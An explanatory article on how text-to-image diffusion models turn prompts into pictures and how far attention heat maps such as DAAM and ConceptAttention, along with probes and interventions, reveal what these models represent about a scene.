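# How text-to-image models represent the scenes they generate: what interpretability research shows and where heat maps fall short

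## How a text-to-image model makes a picture, and what it would mean to explain one

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Examples include Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Alibaba's Qwen-Image and the image generators of OpenAI and Google. Most of the models researchers have been able to examine are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains.

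Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a text-to-image model between the prompt and the picture. Its most familiar product for these models is the attention heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the picture drew on one word of the prompt. The overlay is easy to make and read, but it is harder to say whether it shows how the model arrived at the scene. That depends on how the model makes the picture and on what counts as an explanation.

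### From six words to a picture

Given the prompt "a red cup on a table", Stable Diffusion 1 makes a picture using three main parts: a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, called latent diffusion, to reduce the computation that diffusion requires.

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks (one for text, one for images) that OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption have similar vectors. The encoder always outputs 77 vectors, according to Lu's (2026) textbook on generative models. Six of them correspond to the six words of the prompt, and the rest to padding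 and the markers for the beginning and end of the text. Because the encoder is a transformer, information moves between tokens inside it, so the vector for "cup" can contain information about "red" before image generation begins.

The denoising network works on the latent, a compressed grid of numbers, rather than on pixels. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion 1 uses a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, which makes 16,384 numbers in place of 786,432 colour values. Rombach and colleagues designed it this way because most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive, and a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process that detail at every step. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, and then trained the diffusion model on the compressed images. For the red cup, the latent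 begins as pure Gaussian noise.

At each denoising step, the network takes in the noisy latent zₜ, the step number t and the text vectors τ(y), and outputs an estimate of the noise in the latent. The developers trained it on real captioned images by adding a known amount of noise ε to each image's latent and adjusting the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error of its estimate.

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, τ(y))‖² ]

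When the model generates a picture, a short program called the sampler removes part of the estimated noise and passes the cleaner latent back to the same network, with the same weights, for the next step. The user chooses the number of steps. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) used 15 steps with Stable Diffusion 1, and *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used 30 with version 2. The latent decodes to something close to television static after the first step or two, and to a picture of a cup several steps later.

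Finally, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. It receives only the latent, so some of the fine texture on the cup's glaze comes from a network that had no access to the prompt.

Newer models keep the same loop but change its details. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes Stable Diffusion 3, in which the noisy latent is a straight-line mixture of image and noise, zₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and the network predicts the direction of travel along that line. Errors accumulate less on a straight path than on a curved one, so the sampler can use fewer steps.

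### Where the words enter

In Stable Diffusion 1, the denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. Direct links carry spatial detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Each convolution mixes only neighbouring positions, but the network also has two kinds of attention layers between the convolutions. Self-attention passes information between image positions at any distance, and cross-attention passes information from the prompt to the image positions, which is the only way the prompt enters the network.

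Both kinds of layer compute the same function:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In cross-attention, the layer computes a query vector from each image position, and a key vector and a value vector from each prompt token. These vectors are the rows of Q, K and V. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score for that position and token. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key, keeps them in a range where training stays stable. The softmax then converts each position's scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values.

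Suppose, for example, that the prompt had only three tokens, and that at a position where the cup is taking shape the scores were 2 for "red", 3 for "cup" and 0 for "table". The softmax raises e to each score, which gives about 7.4, 20.1 and 1, and divides each result by the total. The position then takes about 26% of its mixture from "red", about 71% from "cup" and the rest from "table". A heat map for "cup" shows the share for "cup" at every position. In practice, anyone drawing a heat map has to combine many such maps, because each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and does so again at every denoising step.

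The formula gives some reason to read such maps with care. The shares at every position add up to one, so even at a patch of blank wall behind the table, they total 100% across the 77 tokens, including padding. A token's share also doesn't measure its effect. The layer multiplies the share by the token's value and adds the result to what the position already holds, so a token with a large share but a value near zero changes very little.

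Esser and colleagues saw the U-Net's use of a fixed text representation as a weakness, and replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. It cuts the latent into patches of 2 by 2 positions, turns each patch into a token (a latent of 128 by 128 positions becomes 4,096 tokens) and puts the text and image tokens in a single sequence. The two kinds of token have separate weights and interact only in the attention layers, through joint attention. These layers join the text and image keys into one list and the values into another, which *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes as K = [Kₜ; Kᵥ] and V = [Vₜ; Vᵥ], with t for text and v for visual. Any token can draw on any other, so *Seg4Diff* (2025) sorts the attention weights into four blocks: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. The old cross-attention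 map corresponds only to the image-to-text block.

Heat maps are harder to interpret in a diffusion transformer than in a U-Net. In a U-Net, every layer uses the same vector for "cup" from the text encoder at every step. In a diffusion transformer, each block rewrites that vector, and after the first block it may contain information from the emerging picture. A map labelled "cup" from a late block therefore shows attention to the position in the sequence where "cup" started out. The shares of attention on text also no longer add up to one, because image tokens now receive part of the same attention. A faint map for "cup" might mean that the word matters little at that point, but it might equally mean that the patches of the cup are attending to each other.

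The text side has grown as well. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, two versions of CLIP and the 4.7-billion-parameter language model T5-XXL, according to the summary in *oboro* (2025), a paper on training image models with limited data. Stable Diffusion 3's latent is also larger, with 16 numbers per position where Stable Diffusion 1 had four. Qwen-Image gets its text vectors from a full vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, which expects its input formatted as a chat. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that the software therefore wraps the prompt in a chat template. Five of the template's tokens, such as the marker that closes the user's turn, stay at the end of the prompt and enter the image network with it.

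### What "the model represents the scene" can mean

Someone who claims that the model represents the table as lying behind the cup could mean something modest or something very ambitious, and the evidence required depends on which they mean.

The most modest claim is that the property can be read from the activations, the numbers that a layer outputs while the model runs. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict the property (depth at each pixel, say) from those numbers. The basic evidence is that the probe predicts well on images outside its training set, but this is not enough. Activations contain so many numbers that a probe may find a pattern by luck, so Chen and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights as a baseline. Another check is whether the property is already present in the latent that enters the network,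 in which case the probe's success doesn't show that the network computed it. With controls of this kind, they found that depth is readable at steps where the decoded picture still looks like noise.

A probe may be able to read a property from a model's activations even if that property has no effect on the picture. For example, a probe might predict from the activations at step three whether the table will be wooden. It could be detecting a brownish tint that goes with wood in the training pictures, while the layers that later draw the grain depend on something else. Chen and colleagues say of their own method that high probe accuracy shows a correlation but doesn't establish whether the property plays a causal role.

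Testing the stronger claim, that the model uses the information, requires an intervention. Researchers keep the prompt and starting noise fixed, change the activations until the probe predicts that the cup is on the left, and let the model finish the image. If the cup moves left, and comparable changes without the position information do not move it, the information had a causal role. Researchers also need to check what else changed. An edit that moves the cup but also turns the table into a lawn shows that the activations matter, which was already known, but is much weaker evidence about position in particular.

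Whether a property can be read from a network's activations depends on the probe. Most probes are linear, meaning that they predict the property as a weighted sum of activations, but a network can store and use a property in a form that no weighted sum recovers. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and colleagues, who found depth in another diffusion model in a complex non-linear form.

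The most ambitious claim is that an account covers the whole computation. Such an account would identify the parts of the model that place the cup, colour it and put the table under it, and describe how they pass information to one another. Testing it would require disabling everything it leaves out and checking whether the red cup still appears. The account should also predict what the model will do with prompts nobody has tried. Nothing close to this exists for a full text-to-image system. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observe that studies in this field mostly examine one component at a time, at fixed layers or steps, and rarely treat the encoder, denoiser and decoder together. They were presenting a toolkit meant to fix this, so they had some interest in reporting the problem, but their description fits the studies. Even Li and colleagues, who follow information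 through several stages of Qwen-Image, mainly trace the object's identity, which explains little about why the cup stands on the table and not beside it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's computation depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Interpretability researchers distinguish the two because an explanation can have one property without the other, and plausible explanations of image generation are easy to produce.

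The best-known heat map method, DAAM, shows why. Tang and colleagues, who built it, showed human raters a generated picture, a prompt with one word marked in red and the heat map for that word, and asked how well the highlighting reflected the word. The ratings were mostly favourable, and the paper concludes that the maps are "plausible". That word is accurate, because the raters could see whether the map covered the cup but couldn't tell whether the model would have drawn the same cup if that attention had gone elsewhere. An ordinary segmentation program will also outline the cup in the finished picture, without using any information about the model that drew it.

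Something the model depends on can also look like a mistake. Li and colleagues gave Qwen-Image the prompt "An apple" and found that, on average, 23% of the image tokens' attention went to the five leftover template tokens and 2% to the two words of the prompt. Someone who saw maps for those five tokens would probably discard them as an artefact, since the tokens mean nothing. But when Li and colleagues intervened on the model, they found that these tokens help keep the object an apple in the later layers. A heat map for the word "apple" would leave these tokens out, even if it fitted the fruit neatly.

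The same study also shows that explaining one picture can fall far short of explaining the model. For the prompt "An apple", the template tokens drew more attention than the prompt's own words in 98% of measurements, each taken at one head in one layer at one step. Across 1,065 long, detailed prompts, averaging 82 tokens each, the figure fell to 12%. Longer prompts have more words to share the attention, and the template still drew about seven times as much attention per token as the prompt. That per-token difference is a general pattern, but the apple example alone could not have shown which part of the finding was general.

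Some questions are about a single picture, such as why the cup is on the left. The reason may be the starting noise, in which case the answer is a fact about one random draw and doesn't explain how the model handles cups. A claim about the model has to hold over many prompts and many samples of starting noise, and whoever makes it should specify which ones. A heat map is an observation about a single run, though people often read it as a claim about the model.

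### Why methods for classifiers carry over badly

Many of the methods for explaining neural networks on images were developed for classifiers. A classifier takes in a picture and outputs a score for a label such as "cup". To find which pixels raised the score, researchers can compute the gradient (how the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel) or cover parts of the picture and see how much the score falls. Either method produces a heat map over the input picture that marks the evidence for the classifier's decision.

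A generator has no such score. Its output for the red cup is 262,144 pixels, and asking what produced the output means asking about all of them together. Tang and colleagues considered the standard methods before they turned to attention. They ruled out gradients because every pixel would need its own backward pass through all the denoising steps. They also ruled out small changes to the input, because in their pilot experiments even minor ones produced a noticeably different image. Deleting "red" from the prompt may change the cup's colour, but it may also move the cup, add a handle or put it on a different table. Subtracting one picture from the other then shows everything that changed, without separating out the part due to "red".

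A heat map also means something different over a generator's output than over a classifier's input, because the computation being explained produced the things it marks. It can show that the region where the cup ended up drew on the word "cup", but not how the cup came to be there. The final pixels represent the scene trivially, since anyone can look at them, so the interesting question is what the network represents about the scene earlier, before there is anything to see.

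A classifier usually runs once, but the denoising network runs 15 or 30 times or more on its own output, so a change at step two alters the input to every later step. The same layer can matter a great deal early on and hardly at all later. In their study of scene depth, Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 16 self-attention layers at each of 15 steps. That makes 240 probes for one fairly small model, none of which cover the text encoder or the decoder. A map that sums attention over all steps discards their order.

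If a researcher fixes the prompt, the starting noise and the sampler's settings, a generator will produce the same picture again. The researcher can then change one thing inside the network and compare the two pictures to see what kind of difference it made to the scene. This is an advantage over studying a classifier, where the change would show up only as a higher or lower score.

### Which models researchers can open

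Researchers need access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to use probes, interventions or attention maps. Without them, they can only vary the prompt and look at the pictures. When Tang and colleagues began their work in 2022, OpenAI and Google were withholding the weights of DALL-E 2 and Imagen, citing ethical concerns, but Stability AI had just published those of Stable Diffusion. Much of the field's early evidence comes from the Stable Diffusion family simply because its weights were available.

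In late 2026, text-to-image models are still divided between those with open weights and those with closed weights, but the open models have become much stronger. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen Image 2.1, whose image-generating part has 7 billion parameters and runs on consumer graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* compares it with three closed models: OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, Google's Nano Banana 2.0 and Meta's Muse Image. On the AI Arena ranking cited in the article, Qwen Image 2.1 scores 1228, slightly below Google's 1260 and Meta's 1276 and far below OpenAI's 1423. Ideogram 4.0 is also free to download, and The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* reports that only closed models from OpenAI and Google ranked above it on the DesignArena leaderboard. Both developers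 require a separate licence for commercial use, but this does little to hinder research.

Not every model with published weights works in the way described above. On 25 November 2026 NVIDIA released the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B for non-commercial research and evaluation. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), the model is autoregressive, meaning it generates a sequence of visual tokens, much as a language model generates text, and a decoder turns them into an image. It has no denoising steps to probe, so findings about when a layout forms during denoising have no obvious counterpart in it. Outsiders cannot inspect the closed models to see which of the two designs they use.

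## Attention heat maps: how they are made and how well they locate objects

Tang and colleagues built the heat map method DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps) for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and researchers still use DAAM as a baseline for newer methods. They usually compare the methods on segmentation, which tests whether the map for a word covers the pixels of the thing the word names.

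### From attention weights to a mask

For one word, DAAM collects the cross-attention shares from every head, layer and denoising step. The layers work at different resolutions, so the method first stretches each grid of shares to the size of the picture with bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the known points. It then adds the grids together:

D_k(x, y) = Σ F̃_{i,j,ℓ,k}(x, y)

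Here F̃ is the stretched grid for word k at layer i, step j and head ℓ, and the sum runs over all layers, steps and heads. The result is a soft heat map. To get a mask with a hard edge, DAAM marks every pixel whose total is at least a fraction τ of the map's highest total, that is, where D_k(x, y) ≥ τ · max D_k.

Stretching a coarse grid over the image assumes that each position deep in the network controls the matching patch of the image. Tang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the U-Net and the decoder are convolutional, so each position mainly affects its surroundings. That is only roughly true, since the self-attention layers also carry information across the whole image.

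As a toy case, take a picture of four patches and a prompt with three words, "red", "cup" and "table". The cup fills the left half, the table is at the bottom right and the top right is bare wall. The network has two layers with one head each and runs for a single step. The first layer has one position per patch. The second has one position for the whole picture, with shares of 0.3 for "red", 0.2 for "cup" and 0.5 for "table", and stretching copies these to all four patches. Adding the two layers gives:

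| Patch | Contents | "red" | "cup" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | cup | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Top right | wall | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Bottom left | cup | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Bottom right | table | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |

With τ at 0.4, the cut-off for "cup" is 0.4, and the mask correctly covers only the two left patches. Every patch passes the cut-off for "table", which is 0.48, and the cut-off for "red", whose highest total is on the wall. Each cut-off depends on the word's own peak, so a flat map produces a mask that covers the whole picture, however weak the map is. Raising τ to 0.7 makes the mask for "cup" miss the bottom half of the cup.

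The usual score for such masks is intersection over union (IoU), the area in both the mask and the true object divided by the area in either. The mask for "cup" scores 2/2, or 100%, and the mask for "table" scores 1/4, or 25%. The mean of these scores, the mIoU, is 62.5%.

### The first tests

To test DAAM, Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from captions in COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, and another 100 from the same captions with the nouns shuffled to make unlikely scenes. Two annotators outlined every countable noun that appeared in the pictures. Each annotator worked on different pictures, so we don't know how closely their outlines of the same object would have matched.

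On the ordinary captions, DAAM reached an mIoU of 64.8 for nouns among COCO's 80 object classes, with τ at 0.4. Mask2Former, a segmentation program trained on hand-drawn masks of those classes, scored 84.0, and marking the whole picture scored 20.4. When the test included all nouns, DAAM scored 60.7 and Mask2Former dropped to 32.5, because it has no category for most of them. CLIPSeg, which accepts any word but was also trained on hand-drawn masks, scored 71.6. On the unlikely scenes, DAAM's score for the COCO classes was only slightly lower, at 60.8.

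These were good results for a method not trained for segmentation. DAAM also beat the two programs in the test that had learned without masks, the better of which scored 35.8 on the COCO classes. But Tang and colleagues acknowledge that DAAM had an advantage because it receives the prompt, which names the objects to locate.

A word like "running" has no outline to compare a heat map with, so the evidence for such words comes from human ratings. Tang and colleagues took 200 words from each of the 14 most common parts of speech in the captions, for a total of 2,800 word-prompt pairs, and asked three people to rate each map from "bad" to "excellent". They dropped a pair if any of the three found the word too abstract, which left six parts of speech with enough ratings. Maps for nouns, proper nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged around "good", while those for numerals and adverbs were closer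 to "fair". More than 80% of the maps for numerals and adverbs got at least "fair", as did more than 90% of those for the other four parts of speech.

The raters saw the map before deciding what "running" should look like, which probably made them more generous. Tang and colleagues concede that a map for "quickly" could pass as an explanation of "running". A good rating therefore shows that a map isn't meaningless, which is all they claim, but not that it is specific to its word.

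### Spreading adjectives and merged animals

Tang and colleagues also used the maps to study the model, first measuring how much the maps of different words overlap. Pairs of unrelated words had an average overlap of 47.5, slightly more than the 43.4 for pairs with a grammatical link. Such a high overlap between unrelated words suggests that DAAM's maps are generally broad.

The maps for adjectives were broader still, although one would expect the map for "red" to fit inside the map for "cup". On average, 78% of the noun's map lay inside the adjective's, and only 62% of the adjective's lay inside the noun's. To test whether adjectives also affected the image beyond the objects they described, Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while holding all the cross-attention maps fixed to preserve the layout. The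 shed changed along with the shovel, turning grey for "metallic" and wooden for "wooden". Changing the colour of a car also tinted the street behind it.

This is better evidence than a rating, because "rusty" had both a broad map and a broad effect on the picture. But it comes from only a handful of prompts, and "rusty" may not have affected the picture through the attention shown on the map. The vector for "shed" may already have contained "wooden" when it left the text encoder. Because the attention was the same in all three pictures, a heat map could not have shown why one shed was grey and another wooden.

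The other finding is that Stable Diffusion 2.0 was less likely to draw both objects in a prompt when their names were cohyponyms, words for different members of one category, such as "giraffe" and "zebra". Given "a giraffe and a zebra", it often drew only one of the two. Across 1,000 prompts of this form, it drew both objects in 52% of cases when they were cohyponyms and 61% when they were not. The heat maps of the two words also overlapped more for cohyponyms (46.7) than for other pairs (22.9). The model drew both objects in 72% to 78% of cases with low overlap, but in only 10% to 36% of those with high overlap.

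Tang and colleagues think this shows that the model entangles similar objects. They may be right, but the overlap could also result from the failure. If a picture contains only one animal, the maps for both words have only one animal to highlight.

### Comparing outputs instead of weights

DAAM needs the separate cross-attention layers of a U-Net. In a diffusion transformer such as FLUX, one can instead use the attention between image and text tokens, but only for words in the prompt, and adding a word to get its map would change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to map words that are not in the prompt without changing the picture.

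Their method takes a list of concepts, such as "cup", "wall" and "window", and runs them through the network beside the prompt, using the weights that the network already has for text. The attention goes one way. Concept tokens can draw on the image tokens and on one another, but the image and prompt tokens ignore them, so the picture comes out as it would have without them. At each layer, every image patch and every concept then has an output vector o, the weighted mixture of values that attention produced for it. The method scores each pair by the dot product of their output vectors and converts a patch's scores into shares that add up to one:

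φ = softmax(o_x · o_cᵀ)

In this formula, x stands for the image patches and c for the concepts. The final map averages these shares over the last 10 of the 18 layers that process text and image with separate weights.

DAAM maps attention weights, which measure how strongly one token draws on another. This method instead maps dot products, which measure how similar two tokens are after each has gathered its information. The resulting map doesn't show the concept's influence on the picture, because the method prevents the concept from having any.

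The method segments images well. Helbling and colleagues tested it with the fast version of FLUX on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 photographs that mostly show one central object. It had an mIoU of 71.0, compared with 59.9 for FLUX's raw attention and 64.6 for DAAM on SDXL. The score fell to 29.7 when they compared the value vectors instead of the outputs. On 1,449 photographs from Pascal VOC, many of which show several kinds of object, the method scored 51.4, compared with 27.0 for raw attention and 11.0 for DAAM.

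The raw attention weights have other problems that a segmentation score doesn't isolate. For example, *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention concentrates at the corners of the picture.

### Choosing the heads

DAAM weights every attention head equally. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, and in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) asked whether using only the relevant ones improves the map. To rank the heads, they used their earlier technique, which covers 34 visual concepts with ten example words each. While the model generates random pictures, the technique feeds each head one word per concept and counts how often each concept receives the most attention in that head. For "animals",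 they averaged only the maps from the 30 heads with the highest counts.

The test used 100 images generated from prompts like "photo of a zebra", ten for each of ten animals. With τ at 0.4, the selected heads scored 77.7 and DAAM scored 75.4. The 30 least relevant heads scored only 61.7, which is good evidence that heads differ in how well their heat maps locate the animal.

The improvement over DAAM is less certain. Park and colleagues chose to use 30 heads based on the same pictures they used for scoring. At the same threshold, 20 heads scored 70.0 and 40 heads scored 74.1, both below DAAM. The researchers call the findings preliminary and say they tested only one model and one concept.

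For the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. The attention heads chosen for animals highlighted only the rodent, and those chosen for electronics highlighted only the computer mouse. Averaging over all heads hides this difference, which is a clue to how one word produced two objects.

### Measuring information instead of attention

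Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, leave attention out altogether. They add noise to a generated picture, ask Stable Diffusion 2.1 to estimate that noise with and without a given word, and measure how far the two estimates differ at each position of the latent. Summed over noise levels α, this gives the information that the word y carries about the position x:

i(y; x) = ½ ∫ E‖ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α | y)‖² dα

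The information that two words give about an image can be split into four parts, i(y₁, y₂; x) = r + u₁ + u₂ + s. The redundancy r is what both words supply, u₁ is what only the first supplies, u₂ is what only the second supplies, and the synergy s is what the words supply only in combination. Each part has its own heat map. For instance, "bat" and "baseball" have high synergy where the model draws a baseball bat instead of the animal, while "bed" and "mattress" have high redundancy over the bed.

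Zawar and colleagues report no segmentation score to compare with the others. They built sets of prompts for different kinds of word pair, including 242 prompts with ambiguous words, 132 with synonyms and nearly 1,000 with cohyponyms, but they argue mostly from example pictures. They say that DAAM's maps in those examples overlap too sparsely to explain why the model merges two objects. Tang and colleagues, however, found large overlaps for such pairs. The results probably differ because Zawar and colleagues kept only positions more than 1.5 standard deviations above a map's mean, which left little area in each map that could overlap.

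Their numerical results concern gender bias. Across 188 occupations, average redundancy with the occupation was 0.286 for "male" and 0.194 for "female". For "doctor", the figures were 0.871 and 0.090. The redundancy formula also includes each word's probability according to BERT, a language model, so some of the gap could come from BERT rather than the image model.

The most useful part of the study tests whether deleting a word changes the picture, which segmentation can't show. In one picture, the redundancy map suggested that the word "mouse" added little to the rest of the prompt. Zawar and colleagues deleted the word, partly re-noised the picture and denoised it again with the shorter prompt. The mouse stayed and the picture hardly changed, although DAAM's map for "mouse" had been strong. Deleting "laptop" in the same way changed the picture drastically, so the procedure can detect an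 effect. They show a similar case with a cow and a giraffe. In these pictures, a strong heat map covered an object that didn't need the word, but how often this happens is unknown.

### What an overlap score measures

*MAVISEG* (Chakraborty, Che and colleagues, 2026), which includes a comparison on six benchmarks, reports an mIoU of only 5.9 for DAAM on Pascal VOC. DAAM's scores vary greatly from one test to another.

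| Test | Model | Pictures | Rule for the mask | DAAM's mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | generated, one animal | cut-off for each word | 75.4 |
| Tang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | generated, COCO captions | cut-off for each word | 64.8 |
| Helbling and colleagues | SDXL | photographs, one main object | cut-off for each word | 64.6 |
| Helbling and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | photographs, one main object | cut-off for each word | 47.6 |
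| Helbling and colleagues | SDXL | photographs, often several objects | highest-scoring word wins | 11.0 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | SDXL | photographs, often several objects | highest-scoring word wins | 5.9 |

Much of the collapse comes from the rule in the fourth column. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that each DAAM map is informative on its own, but the maps can't be compared between words. In the toy case, for example, a cut-off for "cup" alone outlined the cup perfectly. If each patch instead goes to the word with the highest total, the bottom-left patch goes to "table", which has a total of 1.0 there against 0.6 for "cup", and the cup loses half its area.

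Mean average precision, or mAP, avoids the issue because it measures only whether the object's pixels rank above the others within the word's own map. DAAM scores 75.7 mAP on Pascal VOC and ConceptAttention 71.1, although ConceptAttention is far ahead on mIoU, with 52.7. The ranking of the newer methods also changes with the benchmark. *Seg4Diff*, which takes its maps from the image-to-text attention of Stable Diffusion 3, scores 46.7 on Pascal VOC, below ConceptAttention's 52.7, but leads it by 35.0 to 22.2 on ADE20K, a benchmark with 150 classes.

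A better segmentation is not always a better explanation, because the masks record only where an object ended up. Helbling and colleagues ran their tests on photographs, not on images FLUX had generated. They added noise to each photograph, passed it through the network, and got the best results with a moderate amount of noise. A good score on this test means that FLUX's activations contain the location of an object in an existing photograph. The attention maps of DINO, a vision model that doesn't generate images, scored 69.4 on ImageNet-Segmentation, less than two points below ConceptAttention.

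Researchers can also raise the score by moving further from how the model processed the picture. Chakraborty and colleagues improve ConceptAttention's maps by averaging several denoising steps, comparing each patch with typical examples of the object from 300 other images, and spreading labels from high-confidence patches to similar ones. This adds 4.7 points on Pascal VOC and fills the holes in the maps. They take it as evidence that the network contains more information about objects than earlier methods extracted, which seems fair. However, the refined map is a worse account of what one word did in one picture, because part of it comes from other pictures.

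*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats attention maps as a useful signal of how the prompt's influence spreads over a picture, not as true object masks. If the maps are meant to show that influence, scoring them against object masks will sometimes penalize an accurate map. When "rusty" changes the shed as well as the shovel, a map that covers both is accurate, but scoring it against an outline of the shovel would count the shed as an error. The scores can also leave out objects the model failed to draw. Tang and colleagues outlined only the nouns that appeared in the picture, so if the model left out the zebra, the map for "zebra" did not affect the score.

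## Tests of attention heat maps: does the model depend on what they show?

A heat map can outline an object accurately even if the model would have drawn the same object without the attention shown in the map. To test whether the model depends on that attention, researchers have to change something, such as the attention weights or the tokens that receive them, and compare the images. The results are mixed, partly because of how the attention layer calculates its output.

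### A weight is not an effect

An attention layer gives each image position a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, and a heat map shows only the weights. Suppose that at one position "cup" has a weight of 0.7 and a value of (0.1, 0), while "table" has a weight of 0.3 and a value of (0, 2). The position receives 0.7 × (0.1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 2) = (0.07, 0.6). "Table" contributes more than eight times as much as "cup", even though its weight is less than half as large.

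Removing a token might seem to settle which one matters, but the answer depends on the method of removal.

| Change | What the position receives | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.07, 0.6) | 0 |
| Set the value of "cup" to zero | (0, 0.6) | 0.07 |
| Set the value of "table" to zero | (0.07, 0) | 0.60 |
| Block attention to "cup" | (0, 2) | 1.40 |
| Block attention to "table" | (0.1, 0) | 0.60 |

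Blocking attention to "cup" has the largest effect, although "cup" contributed almost nothing. The shares have to add up to one, so "table" takes over the share that "cup" had, and its contribution rises from 0.6 to 2. In general, blocking a token with share a and value v changes the mixture o by

Δo = a/(1 − a) · (o − v)

A token with a large attention share and a value near zero can still matter a lot, because it reduces the contributions of the other tokens. Attention shares are also never negative, so a heat map can't show that a token pushed a position away from something.

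Different shares can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their values, shares of 25%, 50% and 25% give a mixture of 2, and so do shares of 50%, 0% and 50%. The middle token has the largest share in the first case and none in the second, but the later layers receive the same number in both.

### Earlier disputes over attention and saliency

Researchers debated these issues for language models before image generators. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the debate. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention patterns could lead to identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) removed tokens with high attention and often saw little change, while removing some tokens with low attention caused severe failures. Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished plausibility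 from faithfulness and argued that establishing faithfulness requires an intervention.

Kadem and Zheng describe two tests of faithfulness that came out of this work. Removing what an explanation marks as important should damage the result, and removing what it marks as unimportant should not. Both tests can mislead when two components of a network do the same job, because removing either one changes little, even though removing both would change a great deal.

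A similar dispute concerned saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which pixels mattered to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a classifier's learned weights with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same map. Those maps couldn't have explained what the classifier had learned. The check doesn't directly apply to image generators, because a generator with random weights produces no recognizable scene to lay a map over.

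### A map for an object that isn't there

The simplest problem case for a heat map is a word that the model ignored. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts for which Stable Diffusion leaves out one of the objects. In one example, the model drew a cat but no frog. The map for "cat" covered the cat, but the map for "frog" highlighted unrelated regions. The paper calls such maps "misleading and inaccurate". The softmax gives every token some share of the attention at every position, so each word has a position where its share is highest, whether or not the model drew anything for it.

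They then used attention to bring the missing object back. At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, their method finds the highest share that each object word reaches anywhere in the picture, picks the word with the lowest peak, and adjusts the latent to raise it:

L = maxₛ (1 − max Aₛ),  z′ = z − α∇L

Here Aₛ is the map for word s, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The network's weights stay the same. At three points in the process, the method repeats the adjustment until every object word's map has a peak of at least 0.05 at the first point, 0.5 at the second, and 0.8 at the third.

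The missing objects often appeared. In a survey of 65 people, participants preferred these pictures in 90.7% of responses for prompts with two animals. They preferred those from unmodified Stable Diffusion in 2.3%, and those from StructureDiffusion, an earlier method for correcting such errors, in the other 7%. For prompts with an animal and an object, they preferred these pictures in 77.6% of responses and those from unmodified Stable Diffusion in 13.9%.

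This is evidence that attention to a word and the appearance of its object are closely linked. But the method changes attention only indirectly, by changing the latent. A latent that looks more like a frog will also draw more attention to "frog", so the change to the latent may have produced the frog, with the higher attention only a side effect. High attention also didn't guarantee that the whole object would appear. Chefer and colleagues found that a single patch could have high attention when the model drew only something like the silhouette of a body part, so they smoothed the maps to prevent this.

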